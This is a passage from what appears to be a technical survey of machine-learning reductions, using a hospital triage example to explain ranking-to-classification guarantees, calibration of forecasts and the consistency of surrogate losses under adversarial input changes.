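The factor of 2 is easiest to derive for the order with the fewest disagreements. Let f be the number of mixed pairs that the classifier gets wrong. Consider an order that puts all the urgent patients first and arranges each group to disagree with the classifier as little as possible. It disagrees with the classifier on f mixed pairs, and no order has fewer disagreements within the groups, so the order with the fewest disagreements overall disagrees on at most f mixed pairs. If that order gets a mixed pair wrong, either it disagrees with the classifier on that pair or the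 classifier is wrong too. Each case covers at most f pairs, so the order gets at most 2f mixed pairs wrong.

Balcan and colleagues prove by a longer argument that counting wins achieves the same factor. An order that only approximately minimizes disagreements may not achieve it. The classifier could be right about every mixed pair and still have a cycle among the urgent patients, and an approximate method might misplace a non-urgent patient while breaking that cycle. The ranking would then have a positive loss even though the base error is zero, which violates the condition f(0) = 0 in the test for survival.

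### Why a random choice helps

*An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* (Ailon and Mohri, 2007) uses QuickSort, a standard sorting algorithm. QuickSort picks a patient at random as the pivot, places everyone the classifier prefers to the pivot on the left and everyone else on the right, and repeats the process within each group. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the first pivot determines the order.

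| Pivot | Resulting order | Mixed pairs wrong if only Cal is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cal, Ann, Ben | 0 of 2 |
| Ben | Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 of 2 |
| Cal | Ben, Cal, Ann | 1 of 2 |

The average loss is 1/2, the same as the classifier's error. Each choice of pivot reverses one of the classifier's three answers, the one comparing the other two patients, and each answer is equally likely to be reversed. A cycle that contains both kinds of patient has one right and one wrong answer about its mixed pairs, so on average the reversals leave the number of errors unchanged. Ailon and Mohri prove that in bipartite ranking, QuickSort's expected loss equals the classifier's loss, and its expected regret is at most the classifier's regret.

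No deterministic method can match this. Given the cycle, a fixed rule always puts the same patient last. If that patient is the only urgent one, the list has both mixed pairs wrong, while the classifier has only one wrong. QuickSort puts each of the three patients last a third of the time, so nobody can choose the urgent patient in advance to make the method fail.

A guarantee with a factor of 1 can be useful where one with a factor of 2 is not. Ailon and Mohri give the example of a classifier that errs on 25% of pairs when almost all error is avoidable. A factor of 2 allows a ranking loss of 50%, which is no better than a random order, while a factor of 1 limits it to 25%. QuickSort is also faster than counting wins. For 1,000 patients, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average if there are no cycles, and fewer if the hospital wants only the top of the list, while counting wins takes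 499,500.

However, the factor of 1 is an average over the random pivots. A hospital that sorts its waiting room once has a one in three chance of putting Cal last. Neither paper bounds how far a single run can differ from the average.

The factor also rises when the correct ranking is a complete order instead of two groups. If the correct order is Ann, Ben, Cal, the classifier is wrong about one pair in three. The three QuickSort orders get two, zero and two pairs wrong, an average of 4/9 of the pairs. Ailon and Mohri prove that the expected loss in this general setting is at most twice the classifier's.

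Cycles are common when the pairwise classifier is a language model. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare pairs of emergency patients and pairs of homeless households waiting for housing. In a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons, where items far apart in rank are easy to tell apart, the share of triples that form a cycle shrinks with the square of the list's length. With the language models, that share stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. A person's place in the ranking then depends partly on how the sorting method breaks the cycles. Stronger models may produce fewer cycles, since earlier studies found more cycles with weaker judges.

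Producing few cycles doesn't show that a judge's answers are right. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge that put the patients in a random order and answered according to that order would never produce a cycle. In their tests, the Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most consistent from one run to the next.

### When the best order depends on who else is waiting

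The regret bounds, unlike the bounds on loss, assume that the correct order of two items does not depend on which other items are present. Suppose that a patient with chest pain should go before one with a fever on 70% of days, but that the order should be reversed on the other 30%, when an outbreak fills the room with patients with fevers. A classifier that sees only the two charts does best by always choosing chest pain, so it has zero regret compared with other such classifiers. A method that looked at the whole room could do better on outbreak days, so the ranking has positive regret even though the base regret is zero.

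Balcan and colleagues avoid this by giving the classifier the whole list along with each pair. The alternative is to assume that the best order of any two patients is the same whoever else is present, which Ailon and Mohri call pairwise independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the other patients don't affect each patient's label. A nurse might rate a patient as less urgent when someone worse is in the room, but still compare any two patients the same way.

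Even the weaker assumption fits the AUC poorly. The AUC divides by the number of mixed pairs on the list, so the weight of a mistake about Ann and Ben depends on how many other patients are urgent. Ailon and Mohri consider the assumption reasonable if a misordered pair has the same weight on every list.

### What a ranking does not contain

A model can rank items with zero regret even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In the next table, model A reports the fourth root of each patient's true probability of deteriorating, and model B reports the fourth power.

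| Patient | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.38 | less than 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Both models rank the patients perfectly, because a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves their order unchanged. If the hospital moves every patient with a probability above 0.5 to intensive care, it should move one of these four patients. It would move three using model A and none using model B. Therefore, no transform f with f(0) = 0 can bound the error in a model's probabilities by its ranking regret. This limitation also matters for reward models learned from people's comparisons.

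A patient's number of wins is even less useful to the hospital, because it depends on who else is in the room. Someone who wins all nine comparisons in a room of ten may have nothing worse than a sprained ankle.

Converting probabilities into a ranking needs no further data. As with the ward probabilities in one-against-all, two estimates can come out in the wrong order only if their errors add up to at least the gap between the true probabilities. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) uses this fact to bound ranking regret. Averaged over mixed pairs, the bound is

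ranking regret ≤ √(squared-loss regret) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of urgent patients. The division is costly when urgent patients are rare. With p at 2%, a squared-loss regret of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.51, and a random order already guarantees 0.5. Training on mixed pairs avoids this factor.

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, showed how to use extra labelled data to turn a ranker into a classifier or a probability estimator. To get a classifier, the hospital takes some patients whose outcomes it knows and picks the cut-off on the ranker's score that gives the lowest error. To get probabilities, it fits an increasing function from scores to outcomes, a method called isotonic regression. Suppose six patients, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes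 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving fitted probabilities of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Real samples are much larger, so the averages are less crude.

If the ranker has regret r and the hospital could fit the function to the whole population, the squared-loss regret of the new probabilities would be at most √(8p(1 − p)r). Fitting to a finite sample adds terms to this bound that shrink as the sample grows. With half the patients urgent and r = 0.01, the main term is 0.14, a modest guarantee given that forecasting 50% for everybody has a regret of at most 0.25. With 2% urgent, the main term is 0.04, which is worse than the limit of 0.02 for forecasting 2% for everybody. The main term falls below 0.02 only if r is below about 0.0025.

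The method did better in experiments than these figures suggest. Narasimhan and Agarwal trained rankers on a third of each of two public datasets, one of spam emails and one of internet advertisements, and then discarded that third. They used growing portions of another third either to convert the ranker or to train a new model by logistic regression. Conversion gave lower error when the extra data were scarce, but the new model did better when they were plentiful, because the quality of the old ranking limits what conversion can achieve.

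The cut-off and the fitted function also depend on the population that supplied the labels. A second hospital with half as many urgent cases might be able to reuse the ranking, but it would need its own labelled patients to set the cut-off.

### Mistakes at the top of the list

A hospital often acts only on the top of the list. Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting, 20 of them urgent, and five beds are free. There are 20 × 980 = 19,600 mixed pairs, each with one urgent and one non-urgent patient. If five non-urgent patients head the list and the 20 urgent ones come next, 5 × 20 = 100 pairs are in the wrong order. The ranking loss is about 0.005 and the AUC about 0.995, but all five beds go to non-urgent patients. If the guarantee bounds the ranking loss by twice the classifier's error rate, it does not rule out this list even when the classifier errs on 0.26% of mixed pairs.

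*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order improves the AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. Here the improvement is 1/19,600, whether the swap decides who gets the last bed or who is seen 600th. An urgent patient at the very bottom affects the AUC more, adding 0.05 to the loss, because all 980 non-urgent patients are ranked higher.

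Giving more weight to the top is an obvious repair, but some weightings still produce a small loss when the top of the ranking is wrong. Ailon and Mohri's general bound allows a weighting that counts only pairs involving one of the k patients who truly belong at the top. If k is 5 and five other patients push the true top five down to places six to ten, only 25 of the 4,985 counted pairs are wrong, so the weighted loss is about 0.005. Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, changes the training objective so that high-scoring examples count for more, and lets the user choose how much more.

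Measuring the ranking error only among the patients a model places at the top can be worse than measuring it over the full list. If the top five are all non-urgent, they contain no mixed pairs, so the local error is zero. *Ranking the best instances* warns that minimising this error would select the cases that are easiest to rank, and proposes a local version of the AUC that also rewards a model for getting the right cases into the top group.

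Another common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards corrections near the top more than those further down. McDermott and colleagues found that it can favour groups in which urgent cases are more common. They simulated two groups of patients, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing by this measure improved the ranking for the first group but worsened it within the second, whereas choosing by AUC improved it for both.

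## Calibrated probabilities: what happens when forecasts are combined, converted or acted on

A binary classifier may give the same "yes" to a patient with a 55% chance of deteriorating and to one with a 95% chance, so its answers reveal even less about probabilities than a ranking does. In *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) recovered the probabilities with a reduction called Probing, which trains many classifiers on the same data with different penalties for errors. Langford's project page, *Machine Learning Reductions*, lists Probing as the first reduction with a regret transform.

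### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

For each threshold t between 0 and 1, the hospital trains a classifier with a penalty of 1 − t for a missed deterioration and t for a false alarm. If a patient's true probability of deterioration is p, "no" has an expected penalty of p(1 − t) and "yes" has an expected penalty of (1 − p)t, so "yes" has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above t. Costing, the thinning procedure for weighted examples, turns these training problems into ordinary binary ones. The forecast for a new patient is the share of classifiers that predict "yes".

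With ten thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a patient with a probability of 0.30 should get "yes" from the first three classifiers and "no" from the other seven, which gives a forecast of 0.30. The classifiers may contradict one another, for example with a "no" at 0.15 and a "yes" at 0.25. Langford and Zadrozny sorted the answers to remove such contradictions, but Tasche points out in *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) that averaging the answers has the same effect.

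The regret bound again comes from finding the cheapest way to cause an error. A wrong answer at threshold t raises the expected cost by |p − t|. In the example, a wrong "yes" at 0.35 costs 0.05 and a wrong "yes" at 0.95 costs 0.65, but each raises the forecast to 0.40. The cheapest errors are thus at the thresholds closest to p. With a continuous range of thresholds, moving the forecast by Δ costs at least Δ²/2, so the squared error of the forecast is at most twice the average weighted regret. Costing multiplies the binary regret r by the average weight, which is 1/2 because t and 1 − t both average 1/2 over all thresholds. The two factors cancel:

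average squared error of the forecast ≤ r.

When the binary regret is r, Probing's probabilities have a typical error of at most √r, so a regret of 0.01 means a typical error of at most 0.1. Calibration survives Probing because the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, cannot exceed the average gap between forecasts and true probabilities. The calibration error is therefore also at most √r.

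The regret r must be measured relative to the best of all predictors. Suppose the classifiers cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of patient, whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it is off by 0.2 for every patient. Tasche discusses this problem, called grouping loss. The usual method of training a score and then fitting probabilities to it cannot remove grouping loss, because the fitting step uses only the score.

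Probing has to train or call a classifier many times to produce a precise forecast, whereas a regressor produces one directly. *Regression vs. Classification as a Primitive*, a post on Langford's blog, gives this as one reason to prefer squared-loss regression as the base problem.

### Calibration with more than two labels

Langford and Zadrozny's thresholds also work for groups of labels. Langford and Beygelzimer used them in their output codes and proved that a binary regret of r leads to a squared error of at most 4r in the class probabilities. But low regret is often hard to achieve, and a hospital may settle for calibration alone. With ten wards, it must then decide which frequencies the forecasts should match.

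Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, compare several definitions of multiclass calibration. Confidence calibration concerns only the probability of the predicted ward. Of all patients whose predicted ward has a probability of 60%, whichever ward that is, 60% should belong there. Top-label calibration requires this for each predicted ward separately. Class-wise calibration covers every ward, predicted or not, so 5% of the patients with a 5% forecast for surgery should belong in surgery. Canonical calibration requires that, among patients who receive the same ten probabilities, the frequencies of all ten wards match those probabilities. This is infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five labels.

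An example from Gupta and Ramdas, moved here to the hospital, shows why confidence calibration is not enough.

| Patients | Predicted ward | Stated probability | Share who belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Cardiology | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second half | Neurology | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Overall, 60% of the predictions are right, so the confidence calibration is perfect. Yet the stated probability is wrong for every patient, and the top-label calibration error is 0.4. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this problem in a neural network that classifies photographs. When the network's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched its confidence, but its accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another.

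Their remedy reduces the problem to binary calibration. For top-label calibration, the hospital splits records it did not use for training into groups by predicted ward. Within each group, it labels a record "yes" if the prediction was right, and any binary calibration method can then convert the model's confidence into a probability. For class-wise calibration, it uses all of these records for each ward and labels them as in one-against-all.

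Gupta and Ramdas converted scores to probabilities by histogram binning, which sorts the records by score, divides them into bins of equal size and uses the share of "yes" labels in each bin as the forecast. If every bin has at least b records, the expected calibration error is at most √(1/(2b)), which is 0.1 for 50 records per bin and 0.01 for 5,000. This bound holds for any distribution of patients, provided future patients come from the same distribution.

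They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They used four neural networks, 5,000 photographs for recalibration and 15 bins. The table gives the average calibration errors for one of the networks, ResNet-50. Renormalising means dividing the class probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

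| Type of error and dataset | Original network | Top-label binning | Class-wise binning | Class-wise binning, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.020 | – | 0.018 |
| Top-label, CIFAR-100 | 0.118 | 0.143 | – | 0.081 |
| Class-wise, CIFAR-10 | 0.0046 | – | 0.0028 | 0.0050 |
| Class-wise, CIFAR-100 | 0.0022 | – | 0.0016 | 0.0023 |

Class-wise binning had or tied for the lowest class-wise error with all four networks on both datasets. Top-label binning had mixed results. On CIFAR-10 it reduced ResNet-50's worst error in any bin from 0.315 to 0.107, but on CIFAR-100 it increased the average error. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that the split by predicted class left too little data for rare classes. Dividing 5,000 photographs among 100 classes and 15 bins leaves about three per bin, for which the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.4. Class-wise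 binning has about 333 per bin because it uses all the photographs for every class.

### Renormalising and averaging

In the table, renormalising undid the improvement in class-wise calibration. A hospital with two wards shows how this happens. The cardiology forecast is 0.50 for every patient, which is right on average, and the neurology forecasts are exactly right.

| Patients | True probabilities (cardiology, neurology) | Class-wise forecasts | After renormalising |
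|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Second half | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.38, 0.62 |

The forecasts in the third column are calibrated for each ward, but they add up to 0.7 for half the patients and 1.3 for the others. After renormalisation, none of the four forecasts matches the observed frequency. Renormalising does move the cardiology forecasts closer to the true probabilities, because they now include information from the neurology forecasts. This may be why renormalising improved top-label error in the experiments but worsened class-wise error.

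Averaging two calibrated forecasts has a similar effect. Suppose two models each use a different blood test, and each test is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other. Patients deteriorate with probability 0.1 if both tests are negative, 0.5 if one is positive and 0.9 if both are. A model given only its own test result forecasts 0.3 if the result is negative and 0.7 if it is positive, and is perfectly calibrated.

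| Test results | Average of the two forecasts | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both positive | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The average is underconfident because two negative tests are stronger evidence than one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora that any nontrivial weighted average of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) explains that the problem also affects ensembles of neural networks, which commonly average their members' forecasts.

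Accuracy does survive averaging, in that the squared-loss regret of an average is never more than the average of the individual regrets. Here it is 0.02, compared with 0.04 for each model. A hospital that selected forecasts by calibration alone would reject the average, although it is the most accurate forecast. The hospital can restore calibration by fitting a further conversion to past outcomes, which in this case would turn 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.7 into 0.9. Averaging can improve calibration if the individual forecasts are overconfident, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, warns that the average may remain overconfident when the forecasters are too similar.

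### Why calibrated forecasts lead to good decisions

Suppose an intensive-care bed costs 1 unit and a deterioration on an ordinary ward costs 5. The model forecasts whether each patient would deteriorate on an ordinary ward. A hospital that trusts the forecasts minimises its expected cost by using intensive care whenever the forecast is above 20%. This choice is its best response to the forecast.

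Swap regret measures how much better the hospital could have done by replacing each action with another every time it was used, for example by using an ordinary bed whenever it used intensive care. Each action can have its own replacement. External regret, the more common measure, allows only a single fixed action for every patient, so it is never larger than swap regret.

Best responses to calibrated forecasts have no swap regret. Of 100 patients with a forecast of 30%, 30 would deteriorate on an ordinary ward, so ordinary beds would cost 150 units and intensive care costs 100. The hospital's calculation is therefore correct for this group, and the same is true for every other forecast value. Intensive care was the cheaper choice for every group sent there, so moving all of those patients to ordinary beds could not have reduced the total cost. The same argument applies to moving the patients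 in ordinary beds to intensive care. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) gives a formal version for repeated games.

Small calibration errors do little harm. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in a forecast changes any action's expected payoff by at most 0.01, so switching actions could gain at most 0.02. The average swap regret is therefore at most twice the average calibration error.

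The converse also holds. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are calibrated if and only if best responses to them have no swap regret in any decision problem. When the action is the forecast itself and the penalty is squared loss, any miscalibration produces swap regret. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30% chance on 100 occasions and the event happens on 50 of them, replacing 30% with 50% would reduce its total loss by 100 × 0.2² = 4.

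### Forecasts that are calibrated one action at a time

The argument above applies only when the decision does not affect the outcome. Often a forecaster instead predicts how well each action would work, and checks calibration separately for each action. Suppose there are two treatments, and the forecast for treatment 1 is always 0.5.

| How often | Forecasts (treatment 1, treatment 2) | True success rates | Choice by higher forecast | Success rate of the choice |
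|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | Treatment 1 | 0.2 |
| Half the time | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | Treatment 2 | 0.6 |

Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Treatment 1 succeeds half the time overall, and treatment 2 succeeds 40% of the time when its forecast is 0.4 and 60% when its forecast is 0.6. But choosing the treatment with the higher forecast succeeds only 40% of the time. Giving everyone either treatment would succeed 50% of the time, and choosing the treatment with the lower forecast would succeed 60% of the time, the best possible result. Choosing the higher forecast therefore has an external regret of 0.1 and a swap regret of 0.2.

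The forecasts for treatment 1 are right on average over all patients, but the hospital chooses treatment 1 only for the patients whom that treatment helps least. Each treatment's forecasts have zero calibration error, yet the regret is positive, so no transform f with f(0) = 0 can bound the regret by those errors. Class-wise calibration has the same problem, because it also checks each probability separately. Top-label calibration would reveal the problem here, since treatment 1 succeeds only 20% of the time when the hospital chooses it. But top-label calibration is not enough in general, because it does not check the forecasts for the actions not chosen.

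### Repairs and what they cost

Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average within each group that the decision rule creates. Among the patients for whom a given treatment has the highest forecast success rate, the average forecast for every treatment must equal that treatment's actual success rate. Because the chosen treatment has the highest forecast for each of these patients, its success rate in the group is then at least as high as that of any alternative, so there is no swap regret.

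In the example, treatment 1 has the higher forecast for half the patients. The average forecast for treatment 1 in this group is 0.5, but it succeeds for only 20% of them, so the forecaster lowers the forecast to 0.2. For the other half, the forecaster raises the forecast for treatment 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The hospital now makes the right choice for both groups and succeeds 60% of the time. In larger problems, each correction can change which action has the highest forecast, so the forecaster has to repeat the check.

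Decision calibration requires the forecaster to know which decisions people will make with the forecasts. A hospital with a different loss function would choose different treatments and create different groups to check. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) uses conditions of this type to bound the swap regret of many decision-makers at once. It describes the question of whether such bounds can be independent of the number of actions as important and open.

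Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a forecast to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. With suitable groups, it leads to omniprediction, meaning that every decision-maker can use the same forecast to do at least as well as the best rule in a class H, whatever their loss function.

To see why, take any rule in H for assigning beds, such as one based on age and blood pressure, and include the patients it would send to intensive care and those it would send to an ordinary ward as two groups on the list. Among patients with a 10% forecast whom the rule would send to intensive care, 10% would deteriorate on an ordinary ward. The best response to 10% therefore costs no more for these patients than the rule's choice. Summing over all forecasts and both kinds of bed, best responses cost no more than following the rule. Changing the costs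 changes the best responses but not the forecasts, so one set of forecasts can serve every hospital.

This takes a lot of data. A group that makes up 1% of 100,000 patients has 1,000 members, or 100 for each of ten forecast values. A frequency estimated from 100 patients has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. For a rich class H, finding the groups in which the forecasts are wrong is also a difficult learning problem.

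U-calibration is a weaker requirement. According to *U-Calibration* (2023), it ensures low external regret, but not low swap regret, for anyone who best-responds to the forecasts, whatever their payoffs. Suppose that half of all patients deteriorate, and a model forecasts 75% for each of them and 25% for everyone else. The forecasts are miscalibrated, but they are never worse for a decision-maker than a constant forecast of 50%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes a predictor like this, which has zero U-calibration error. A hospital that sends patients with forecasts between 20% and 60% to a step-down unit would still send the half who don't deteriorate, although none of them needed it.

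In the two-treatment example, a U-calibrated forecast of the joint outcomes would guarantee a success rate of 50%, whereas full calibration would guarantee 60% if the forecasts still distinguished the two situations. U-calibration is attractive mainly for its speed, since a forecaster making forecasts one at a time can keep the total external regret over T rounds to the order of √T. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* notes that forecasters can achieve √T rates for swap regret too, so there is little reason to accept U-calibration's weaker guarantee.

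### Calibration from no-regret learning

So far, the patients have come from a fixed population. In sequential forecasting, the forecaster announces a probability in each round, and an adversary who knows everything that happened in earlier rounds chooses the outcome. No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated here, because the adversary can work out the next forecast, then make the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Each probability the forecaster uses is then always wrong by at least 0.5 in the same direction. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated if the adversary does not see the current forecast before choosing the outcome.

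One proof uses approachability. In 1956, Blackwell gave conditions under which a player in a repeated game with vector payoffs can force the average payoff towards a target set. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan proved in 2011 that this problem is equivalent to no-regret learning, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for either yields one for the other.

For calibration, the reduction works as follows. The forecaster uses only a grid of about m evenly spaced probabilities. In each round, a no-regret learner assigns every grid value p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1. If the forecaster then announces p, the learner's reward is w(p) × (outcome − p), where the outcome is 1 or 0. The best fixed weights in hindsight are +1 for values that were too low on average and −1 for values that were too high. Their total reward is exactly the total calibration error, so

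calibration error = learner's reward + learner's regret.

The forecaster can keep the learner's expected reward close to zero. If the weight at 0 is not positive, it forecasts 0, and if the weight at 1 is not negative, it forecasts 1. In both cases the reward cannot be positive. Otherwise, the weights change from positive to negative somewhere on the grid. The forecaster then picks at random between the two neighbouring values where this happens, with probabilities chosen so that the expected reward does not depend on the outcome. That expected reward is at most the grid spacing, 1/m per round.

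Over T rounds, the reward is therefore at most T/m, and the learner's regret is of the order of √(mT). Setting m to about T^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives a total error of the order of T^(2/3), as Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. For a million rounds, m is 100 and the total error is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. The reduction thus turns a bound on the learner's regret into a bound on the forecaster's calibration error. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) describes the reverse direction, in which responding to calibrated forecasts solves approachability problems.

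The T^(2/3) rate went unimproved for more than two decades. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues reduced the exponent by a small, unspecified amount and proved that no forecaster can do better than the order of T^0.54389. They analysed a board game in which each cell represents a small range of probabilities. One player picks an empty cell, and the other marks it plus or minus according to whether forecasts there will tend to be too low or too high. Later moves in other cells can erase some marks, just as a forecaster can use later events to correct earlier errors. The calibration error is smaller when fewer marks remain at the end.

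Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better marking strategy and the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. They prove that a forecaster achieving this exponent exists but do not provide an efficient one. Zhang gives an algorithm that improves on T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount and takes roughly T^3.5 steps. This is efficient in theory, but a million rounds would take about 10²¹ steps.

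| Measure | Known result | Order of magnitude for a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, classical upper bound | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Calibration error, upper bound of Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Calibration error, lower bound of Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration error, upper and lower bounds | √T | 1,000 |

Smooth calibration error, in the last row, treats nearby forecasts as almost the same. Ordinary calibration error can change greatly when forecasts change only slightly. If half the outcomes are 1 and every forecast is 50%, the ordinary error is zero. But if each forecast differs from 50% by its own tiny amount, every round counts as a separate forecast value, and the total ordinary error rises to about T/2, while the smooth error barely changes.

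Qiao and Zheng had shown that a forecaster can keep the smooth error to the order of √T, but their lower bound was only T^(1/3). *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proved that error of order √T is also unavoidable. Fair coin tosses are not enough to force this much error, because the forecaster can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts. Ji and Gu's adversary counters those corrections by making the next event more likely when events have happened more often than the forecasts implied, and less likely in the opposite case. If the cumulative error reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats a single outcome until the end so that the error cannot shrink.

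Smooth calibration suits decision-makers whose actions change gradually with the forecast, but the hospital's cut-off at 20% is abrupt. Suppose half the patients have a forecast of 19.999%, and 40% of them would deteriorate on an ordinary ward. The other half have a forecast of 20.001%, and none of them would deteriorate there. The smooth calibration error is almost zero because the two groups' errors cancel, but the hospital gives every intensive-care bed to a patient who does not need it.

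## Robustness to worst-case inputs

If a hospital assigns beds by a cut-off on a forecast, someone can tamper with the assignments by slightly changing a chart to move the forecast across the cut-off. Similarly, a change to a photograph that no person would notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Robust risk measures this vulnerability as the error rate under the worst permitted changes.

Some reductions preserve a low robust risk without modification. Suppose each of the ten classifiers in one-against-all has a robust risk of 1%. Whenever an altered chart sends a patient to the wrong ward, at least one of the ten classifiers must be wrong about that chart, so an adversary can misdirect at most 10% of patients. The usual proof considers each chart separately, so it applies to altered charts as well as genuine ones.

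The hospital still needs binary classifiers with a low robust risk, and ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

### Training on worst-case losses

The usual remedy is adversarial training. For each patient in the training data, the algorithm searches for the permitted change that gives the highest surrogate loss, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The base problem is to minimise the average of these worst-case losses, and the target problem is to achieve low robust risk.

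A surrogate loss is consistent for a risk if the regret for that risk shrinks to zero whenever the surrogate regret does. Without an adversary, the hinge, squared and exponential losses are all consistent. All three are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for robust risk.

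The counterexample uses only one reading per patient, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Half the patients at every reading deteriorate. An adversary can shift the reading by up to 1. The reading doesn't help predict who will deteriorate, so the lowest possible robust risk is 50%, which the hospital achieves by giving everyone the same answer.

Suppose a model scores every reading 0.01 except 0, which it scores −0.01, and a positive score means "will deteriorate". If a patient will deteriorate, the adversary shifts the reading to 0, which is within reach from anywhere between −1 and 1, and the model wrongly predicts "stable". If a patient is stable, the adversary leaves the reading alone, or moves it slightly if it is 0, and the model wrongly predicts "will deteriorate". The model is therefore wrong about every patient. Its margin under attack is always −0.01, so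 its hinge loss is 1.01.

| Score | Worst-case hinge loss | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every reading | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01, but −0.01 at a reading of 0 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 0.0001, but −0.0001 at a reading of 0 | 1.0001 | 100% |

The lowest possible hinge loss is 1, so the model in the last row has a surrogate regret of 0.0001 and a robust regret of 0.5. Smaller scores bring the surrogate regret as close to zero as we like without reducing the robust regret. If the surrogate regret is exactly zero, every reading must have the same score, and the robust regret is zero too. Any transform for the hinge loss must therefore jump from 0 to at least 0.5 as soon as the surrogate regret is positive. The continuity condition in the test for survival rules out such a transform.

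The same thing happens with every convex loss φ. When both labels are equally likely for a chart, a score of s has an expected loss of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s). Convexity makes this at least φ(0), so zero is always among the best scores for that chart. A model with scores close to zero can switch sign from one chart to the next with almost no increase in surrogate loss, but each switch lets the adversary cause a wrong answer.

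Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. Under mild assumptions, a loss is consistent for robust risk if and only if some score s does better than zero on an evenly balanced chart:

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0).

The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It is 1 for every wrong answer, falls linearly as the margin rises from 0 to ρ, and is 0 for larger margins. With ρ = 1, on a balanced chart, a score of 0 has a loss of 1 and a score of 1 has an expected loss of ½. In the counterexample, the model with tiny scores has a worst-case loss of 1, while the best possible is ½. Its surrogate regret is therefore ½, the same as its robust regret.

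Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, quotes a bound under which the robust regret for this loss is never more than the surrogate regret. Other losses that meet the condition also have linear transforms, but the factor can be larger. For the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(s−1)), where s is the margin, Frank's general formula gives a factor of about 11. The shift of 1 in the exponent is essential because, without it, every score has the same expected loss on a balanced chart, so zero is again among the best scores.

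Non-convex losses are harder to minimise. The ρ-margin loss has zero slope wherever the answer is wrong, so its gradient there does not indicate how to correct the mistake. This is one reason convex losses remain standard in adversarial training despite the theorem.

The choice of loss can matter for simple models too. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, fitted linear classifiers to a small artificial dataset using a hinge loss and a non-convex ramp loss. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points lay close enough to the boundary for an adversary to push them across, compared with 1.2% with the ramp loss. However, the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unaltered points.

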